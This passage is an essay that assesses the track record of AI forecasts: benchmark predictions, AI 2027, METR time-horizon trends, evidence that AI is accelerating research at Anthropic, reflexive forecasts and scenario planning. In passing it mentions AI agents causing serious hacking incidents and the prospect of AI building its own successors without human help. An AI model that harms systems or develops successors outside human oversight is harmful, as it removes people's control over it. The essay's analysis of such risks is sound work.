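Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because many participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The SWE-bench Verified forecast may have been too high partly because the test was faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI reported flawed test cases in at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. It also reported that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised scores.

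The participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, tried to cover a wider range of abilities. In January 2026 she listed tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and harder ones she gave a 20% chance. She checked them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI systems had already met her 80% prediction of a perfect score at that year's mathematics olympiad, and had arguably met her 20% prediction of research worthy of a top mathematics journal. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

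A disagreement about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters resolved quickly. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 the institute thought that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own test, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that ten professional forecasters had outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The 0.26-point gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

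So Cowen was much closer, at least for ordinary questions. It is less clear how well AI can forecast the effects of a policy that a government might adopt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a year earlier AI systems had been significantly worse at these conditional questions, and that researchers were still preparing a better test.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. It is a detailed story published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over all coding work at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. It is therefore reasonable to score the story's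 pace as a forecast, though its authors didn't expect every detail to come true.

Kokotajlo already had a good record with this kind of writing. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it almost entirely right. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027.) Two events came earlier than he predicted. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected more AI-generated propaganda than appeared.

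In early 2026 the group graded AI 2027 against the events of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, where 50% would mean that things took twice as long. The parts varied a lot:

- The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
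- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.
- The story had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

For the last item, 0.66 seems the fairer score, because the graph is what readers saw in 2025.

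By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The increase isn't clear evidence that AI progress had sped up, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75% in the first grading. The group also admits some larger misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had barely moved.

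Kokotajlo and his colleagues are grading their own work, but they have published their errors, and other results suggest that they forecast well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 participants in the 2025 survey, and that two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. His RE-Bench forecast hurt his score most, because he predicted faster progress than occurred.

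Their forecasts for the most important milestone in their story, the Automated Coder, have moved both later and earlier. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's timelines lengthened during 2025. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it had moved slightly earlier again.

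One of the group's current methods shows how much such a date depends on uncertain inputs. Suppose AI makes software engineers $u$ times as fast today, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of $U$. If $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the milestone will arrive in

$$T = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

months. Kokotajlo's estimates are $u = 2$, $U = 20$ and $d = 5$, which give 21 months. But a METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considers too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4. With $u = 1.2$ the formula gives 33 months, and with $u = 4$ it gives 13. The group is encouraged that two other methods, which use revenue and time horizons, give similar dates. This is modest support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing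 views.

### Dates for general AI

Some predictions of human-level AI have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it rates mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his project would have AI as good as him at proving theorems by the end of 2025, but it did not.

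Forecasts by larger groups have also moved later at times. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about when "weakly general" AI will be built, defined as a single system that can pass a kind of Turing test, do well on two other written tests and learn an old Atari game. In 2023 the median forecast was around 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. The median for a stricter question about general AI was then October 2032.

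The weaker date slipped by about two years while AI was improving faster than most forecasters expected. This may be partly because the question requires an odd combination of four tasks, and AI companies have little reason to train and test one system on exactly that combination. If so, the date is weak evidence about AI's general progress.

Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND, a US research organisation. Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Yet the same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by adoption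 alone. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

### A doubling time that shortened

METR's time horizons offer a cleaner test of trend extrapolation, because METR published a growth rate before the later results came in. To measure a model, it times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and lets the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that can be written as

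$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time.

In its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 some 346 days later, so the trend predicted

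$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 190 \text{ minutes}$$

or a little over 3 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, as Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). To reach 12 hours in that time, the horizon had to double about every 97 days.

The measurement is imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest ones. In March 2026 METR also corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The old trend was still too low, because the bottom of the interval is well above the 190 minutes it predicted, and a 20% correction is small compared with a nearly fourfold gap.

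But the trend will be harder to test next time. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If progress speeds up or slows down from here, the data may not clearly show it.

On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line, so a shorter doubling time is a location shift in the growth rate. Such a shift is hard to recognise early. In January 2026, Cotra knew that recent growth might be faster than the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast only to 24 hours and gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours.

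The choice of doubling time matters more in longer forecasts. From a starting point of 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2027, while a doubling time of 97 days gives about 1,700 hours (ten months of full-time work).

On a different measure, progress sped up and then held steady. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. A forecaster who extended the new rate for 13 months would have predicted about 166 for September 2026, while the old rate would have given about 158. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

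The earlier trend stopped giving accurate forecasts, but the trend that replaced it worked well for more than a year. A forecaster who gave up on trends after the break would have missed a good forecast. Forecasters in August 2025 also had an advantage over those in early 2024, because they had more than a year of data from after the break. Forecasters can't predict the next change from recent growth, and AI's growing use in AI research could cause one.

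### Jobs and other effects

A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about its effects, which also depend on costs, laws and how firms organise work. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They didn't try to predict how many jobs would disappear, but many people read the figure that way. As a forecast of job losses it did badly, since US employment grew over the next ten years.

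In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and a health system that had followed Hinton's advice would now have a shortage. Even an AI that read every scan better would replace only part of the job, because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses.

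The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, don't find widespread job losses, but they do find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar pattern in hiring. The share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with no more than a year of experience fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% by late 2025. Some panellists attribute the fall to AI and others to the wider economy, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040.

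Firms are using AI more, but its effect on their profits is less clear. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

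Even the effect of AI on a single worker is hard to forecast. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI tools on some tasks and not on others. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with them, and afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. METR later found a small speedup, which suggests that the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

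Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI's effects. The participants in the 2025 survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, even though they were unusually confident about AI. Epoch AI found that many of them had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. A forecast that AI companies will earn a lot is much easier to get right than one about employment, because it doesn't require predicting what their customers will gain from AI or whom those customers will stop hiring.

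### What we can learn before general AI arrives

Every forecast of general AI whose date has passed was too early. These failures justify distrust of people who confidently announced early dates, but they don't show that later dates are right. Until general AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can fail. A forecast of 2100, for example, can't be shown to be wrong before then unless general AI arrives first.

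Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can check the calibration of forecasts of general AI without them. A year without general AI provides little evidence about how accurate those forecasts are, just as ten years without nuclear war were only weak evidence in favour of the proliferation specialists.

Researchers can learn more by scoring the assumptions behind a forecast. In 2020 Cotra published a model that estimated when computing power would become cheap enough to train AI that could transform the economy. Alexander later reviewed its inputs (quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). He found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to an improvement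 of about 4 times, and 200% to about 240 times. Cotra had said at the time that she was least sure of her estimate for algorithms.

Accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle when general AI will arrive, because people who agree on future scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil. Lifland expects general AI far sooner than Erdil does, and a major reason is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. High scores on the next set of tests would therefore give Erdil little reason to change his forecast.

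The wide spread of current forecasts seems justified given this record. The Forecasting Research Institute defines general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert on its panel gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, she expects this by 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. These are forecasts of what the panel will say, which may differ from what is true. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out that it had blurred this distinction for another question.

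Two more tests of AI forecasts have set dates. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes that prediction precise enough to check and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

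## Will advanced AI make the future harder to forecast?

Advanced AI could make forecasting harder in four ways. It could change how fast AI itself improves. It could become too capable for the tests that researchers use to measure it. Forecasts about it could change what people do. And there may be no past event similar enough to provide a base rate. People who expect the future to stay forecastable reply that new technologies take decades to spread, and that some trends have continued even as their causes changed many times.

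### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps with AI research, each improvement can make the next one come sooner. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this process, if taken far enough, could produce an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

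A simple growth equation shows why such feedback is a problem for trend extrapolation. Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, and let it grow at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^p$$

The exponent $p$ measures the strength of the feedback, because raising $A$ by 1% speeds up progress by about $p$%. If $p = 1$, growth is exponential and the percentage growth rate never changes. If $p$ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, because new ideas get harder to find faster than better AI helps to find them. If $p$ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. Starting from $A = 1$, the solution for $p \neq 1$ is

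$$A(t) = \big[1 + (1-p)\,t\big]^{1/(1-p)}$$

| Time | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 29 | 55 | 165 |
| 8 | 360 | 3,000 | 9.8 million |

At time 1, the outer cases differ from the middle one by about 5%, which is less than the error in most measures of AI progress. By time 8, the highest is about 27,000 times the lowest. (At time 10 it becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being realistic before then.)

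Each column follows a fixed rule, so a forecaster who knew $p$ could predict any of them exactly. But she has to estimate $p$ from early data that barely distinguish the cases, and $p$ may change as AI takes over more of the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which side of 1 the feedback is on. Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

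1. Researchers double the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that a given level of ability takes half the computing power. This adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. The better model helps with research. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double it.
3. Doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms again, judging by past growth rates.

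So if each point adds more than about 15%, progress accelerates even with no extra researchers or computers. To calculate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff had estimated. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help, so the speedup works out at 9% a point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms leads to a further gain of slightly less than half, and each further gain is smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They think the staff's estimate was very likely too high.

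Two months later, there was better evidence that AI was already speeding up progress. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

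In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models. Anthropic still did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

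Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

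Even if the pace has doubled, $p$ may still be below 1. If AI doubled the speed of research but never increased it further, the trend would become steeper once and then continue in a straight line. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying progress, which may look like ordinary acceleration at first. Studying one company may not be enough to detect it. For example, if each gain at either of two companies led to further gains worth 70% of it at the same company and 40% at the other, neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would have a feedback strength of 1.1.

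An acceleration could also end quickly. If half the cost of training a model comes from steps that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half would only double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that end once AI has exhausted the easy improvements and only the hard ones remain.

Forecasters would struggle to spot such spurts from public data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the change of pace is clear only in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models. Public scores still seemed to follow the trend of the previous two years in September 2026. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

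Forecasters can just as easily overreact to one new result. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in index scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which gave an estimate of 87 hours. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so even a correct estimate of the jump would have been poor evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

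### Tests that stop measuring progress

Forecasters can only extrapolate a trend if they can keep measuring it, and AI benchmarks quickly become too easy for the best models. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models all score near the maximum. When MMLU appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86%, and many later models were only a few points apart.

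A saturated test can hide a large improvement. Suppose a new model's odds of answering each question correctly are seven times the old model's. If the old model scored 50%, the new one will score 88%. If the old model scored 97%, the new one will score 99.6%, a gain of about five questions on a 200-question test. A few faulty questions could hide that gain.

Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In one study, GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

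It is also hard to predict how long a test will stay difficult for AI. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the FrontierMath problems to "resist AIs for several years at least", but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over a quarter of them (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, 2025).

Forecasters can still measure what goes into AI. Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and investment among the most robust signals, and companies can't inflate these, as they can benchmark scores, by training models on the test answers. But these signals are only indirectly related to what AI can do. The pace of progress at Anthropic apparently doubled without any faster growth in training compute, so a forecaster who followed only compute would have missed the change. Cunningham and colleagues also report that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are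 uncertain, partly because companies don't publish the figures.

Researchers can also replace tests that have become too easy and run older models on the new tests to join the results into one long series. Epoch AI's index works this way. Its accuracy still depends on someone producing hard new tests faster than AI masters them, which becomes difficult once tasks take people weeks and every human comparison is expensive.

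### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, by changing investment, careers and laws. This effect is called reflexivity, and it can make a forecast more accurate. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became what Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." It started as a description of past progress, but chip companies then used it as a baseline for joint plans, and any company that fell behind the curve expected to lose to its rivals.

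In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices and thereby affect them. In a simple version, the outcome $y$ depends on the forecast $f$:

$$y = a + b f$$

Here $a$ is what would happen if the forecast were zero, and $b$ measures how strongly people react. If prices would rise 2% under a forecast of zero growth, and each point of forecast growth attracts enough buyers to add half a point, then a forecast of 2% produces growth of 3%. If the forecaster corrects her forecast to 3%, prices rise 3.5%. By repeating this correction she approaches 4%, the only forecast that comes true. In general, the self-consistent forecast is

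$$f^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

For a warning, $b$ is negative. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if nobody expects it, and each point of announced risk prompts enough precautions to reduce the chance by half a point. A forecaster who announces 30% reduces the chance to 15%, so her warning makes her own forecast too high. If she announces 20%, she is correct. But if each point reduced the chance by two points, repeated corrections would never settle. A forecast of 30% would eliminate the danger, the next forecast would be 0%, people would relax, and the chance would return to 30%. The correct forecast is 10%, but the forecaster can find it only if she knows how people react.

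Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general result: under certain conditions, repeatedly corrected predictions converge if they affect outcomes weakly enough. Nobody has measured how strongly AI forecasts affect outcomes. Past effects may also be a poor guide once people's expectations change, for much the same reason Lucas distrusted models fitted under an old policy.

A forecast that AI will soon automate its own research may slow AI development by persuading governments to regulate it, but it may also speed development up by attracting investment. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing AI development, in which he called the size of the risks "something we could change with our actions" (as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by Mowshowitz). He announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model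 by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and he asked Congress to make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can verify the delay. The company's shares rose about 7% on the day of the news, though demand from index funds could explain some of that. Even if the delay was real, six weeks is short when forecasts of general AI differ by decades. Longer waits required by law would matter more. In Burtsev's model, a longer delay between generations of AI slows self-amplifying progress but does not stop it.

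So far there is little sign that warnings about AI have proved wrong because people acted on them. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since a disaster that people prevented looks much like one that was never going to happen.

Reflexivity can also reduce the data available to forecasters. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. Companies may therefore have the most reason to keep secret the evidence that would best help outsiders forecast the next acceleration.

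### What to compare advanced AI with

To use a base rate, a forecaster must choose a reference class, the group of past cases she will treat as similar. Reasonable reference classes often give similar answers to ordinary questions, but they give different answers to questions about advanced AI. Kolt and colleagues observe that some people see AI as an important software product and others as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks.

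If AI resembles electricity or the computer, it may help to keep economic growth near its usual rate. At 2% a year, an economy becomes 1.8 times as large after 30 years. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, which raised long-run growth roughly tenfold or more, growth might reach 20% a year, which would make the economy about 240 times as large over the same period. AI could also resemble the arrival of a new, more capable species, as when modern humans spread across the world while other human species died out. A forecaster who starts from that case will worry more about who ends up in control than about growth.

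Better statistics can't settle the choice between the classes, because there has been only one Industrial Revolution and only one species like ours. If the forecaster gives each class a weight instead of choosing, her average forecast depends mostly on the weight of the class she considers unlikely, and she has no data for setting that weight. With 90% on ordinary growth and 10% on a new industrial revolution, her average forecast is that the economy will be about 25 times as large, which neither class supports. If she lowers the 10% to 5%, the average falls to about 14.

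She can test the comparisons sooner by working out what each one predicts for the intervening years. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth that fast would be strong evidence against the comparison with electricity long before the economy had grown 240-fold. This test helps less if capabilities first advance inside AI companies, because economic statistics might not show the change until after the important decisions have been made.

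### Slow adoption and long trends

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will affect society no faster than people and institutions can adopt it. An invention must first become a useful product, and then firms have to reorganise their work around it. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned the factory. Firms that use AI likewise have to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and better software doesn't remove most of these delays.

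Slow adoption would make AI's effects easier to forecast even if its capabilities advanced suddenly. Suppose a breakthrough doubles what AI could contribute to the economy, and each year firms start using a tenth of the remaining potential. Then 10% of the effect arrives in the first year, 41% within five years and 65% within ten. A forecaster who missed the breakthrough would still have years to revise her forecasts before most of its effects arrived.

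The economic evidence so far mostly fits this account. In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of the Danish labour market that found minimal economic effects through early 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company.

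One would also expect these results early in a faster transformation, because firms often invest in a new technology for years before it pays off. Sufficiently capable AI might remove some of the obstacles itself, for example by learning a firm's procedures and redesigning them. Today's adoption rates are weak evidence about whether it could do this.

The argument from slow adoption also applies less well to AI companies, which can use a new model in their research before releasing it. Some harms do not depend on wide adoption either, such as the several serious hacking incidents that AI agents caused in 2026. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to trust forecasts of employment and output over the next few years than forecasts of what AI companies will build or what might go wrong with it.

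The other argument for predictability is that some trends continue even when the methods behind them change. Moore's law continued through several generations of chip-making methods. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although researchers changed their algorithms and chips. The compute needed to match GPT-2 on a standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Such trends can last because they combine many separate improvements, and when one method stops working, people put more effort into others.

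But steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If AI research follows the relation they estimate, tripling the effort every year triples the efficiency of algorithms every year. If companies ran short of money or electricity and effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would eventually grow only 1.5-fold a year too. Three years at the slower rate would bring a 3.4-fold gain, compared with 27-fold at the faster rate.

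A long trend is good evidence about the future only while its inputs keep growing as before. AI could increase research effort, but local opposition to data centres could hold it back. Such opposition led to at least 20 cancelled projects in the United States in early 2026. Even if AI does more and more of the research, the trend may not accelerate, because progress may need the extra effort just to continue at the same rate.

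### Could AI forecasters make up for it?

AI may make the world harder to predict, but it may also supply better forecasters. In Wilson's 2026 results, the best AI systems forecast nearly as well as professional forecasters. AI systems can answer thousands of questions and revise every forecast daily. That should help most just after a structural change, when the forecasters who update first regain their accuracy fastest.

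But AI systems would have to improve considerably just to keep forecasts as useful as they are now. If AI made events unfold twice as fast, a forecaster who can now predict events 400 days ahead might manage only 200 with the same skill. Good results on ordinary questions also don't show that AI systems can foresee a new kind of change. They too learn from past data, and forecasting faster wouldn't keep them from extrapolating the wrong trend.

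Consulting many AI systems may add less than it seems. If the errors of $n$ forecasters each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 forecasts removes about 79% of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for AI systems trained on much the same text, it removes about 20%. Adding another 900 forecasters makes almost no difference. If investors and governments all relied on these systems, they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

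## What does scenario planning offer, and does it work?

Scenario planning helps people prepare for several possible futures when they can't trust a forecast. They describe a few scenarios and test their plans in each one, usually without saying how likely each scenario is. Companies and governments have used the method for decades. The few experiments on it suggest that it changes how people judge their options, but there is little evidence that their plans work better as a result.

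### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Scenario planning began at RAND, which the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. According to *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), the Allies had used statistics to improve their wartime tactics. RAND's researchers tried to do the same for nuclear strategy, but there had never been a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Under their first model, which gave no weight to pilots' lives, the best strategy was to attack with a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers that carried no bombs. The United States didn't have enough fissile material to arm the planes, so they would serve only to overwhelm Soviet air defences.

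Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, proposed writing imaginary case histories, which he called "ersatz experience". An official who had worked through an invented crisis would at least have something to compare a real one with. This partly makes up for the lack of a reference class, but invented cases can't supply a base rate, because their number depends only on what the author chooses to write.

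Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, made scenario planning famous in business. In the early 1970s the oil industry expected demand to keep growing and oil to stay cheap. Wack and his colleagues noticed that some oil-producing countries would soon have little reason to keep raising output, because they already earned more than they could usefully spend. They gave Shell's managers scenarios in which oil became scarce and its price jumped. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price roughly quadrupled. Shell's admirers credit the scenarios with helping it adapt faster than its rivals.

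The Shell story is good evidence that scenarios can draw managers' attention to a danger before it arrives, but weak evidence that the method works in general. It is a single case, told mostly by people who took part, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios. If Shell had prepared for a shock that never came, few people would now remember it. Wack himself wrote in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that most of Shell's decision-makers had not begun to act on the scenarios when the crisis came.

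Wack also relied on judgments of likelihood. His first scenarios merely combined uncertainties that the managers already knew about, and had little effect. His later set included the future the managers expected, in which the oil business carried on as before. He persuaded them partly by arguing that this future was very improbable because it would take three miracles at once.

### The procedure, step by step

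Suppose a health ministry has to decide how many radiologists to train. Training takes many years, so the ministry can't wait to see how good AI becomes at reading scans. It could use scenarios as follows.

1. *State the decision.* The ministry is considering three plans. It could train 1,000 radiologists, or only 400. It could also train 700 and give another 300 doctors a broader course, after which they can work as radiologists or in another specialty.
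2. *List the driving forces.* These include the number of elderly patients, the price of scanners, the quality of AI and the law on who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.
3. *Find the critical uncertainties.* These are the forces that matter most to the decision and are hardest to predict. The number of elderly patients matters, but it is fairly predictable because these people are already alive. The ministry picks two others: whether AI will be able to read most scans without help, and whether the law will require a doctor to sign each report.
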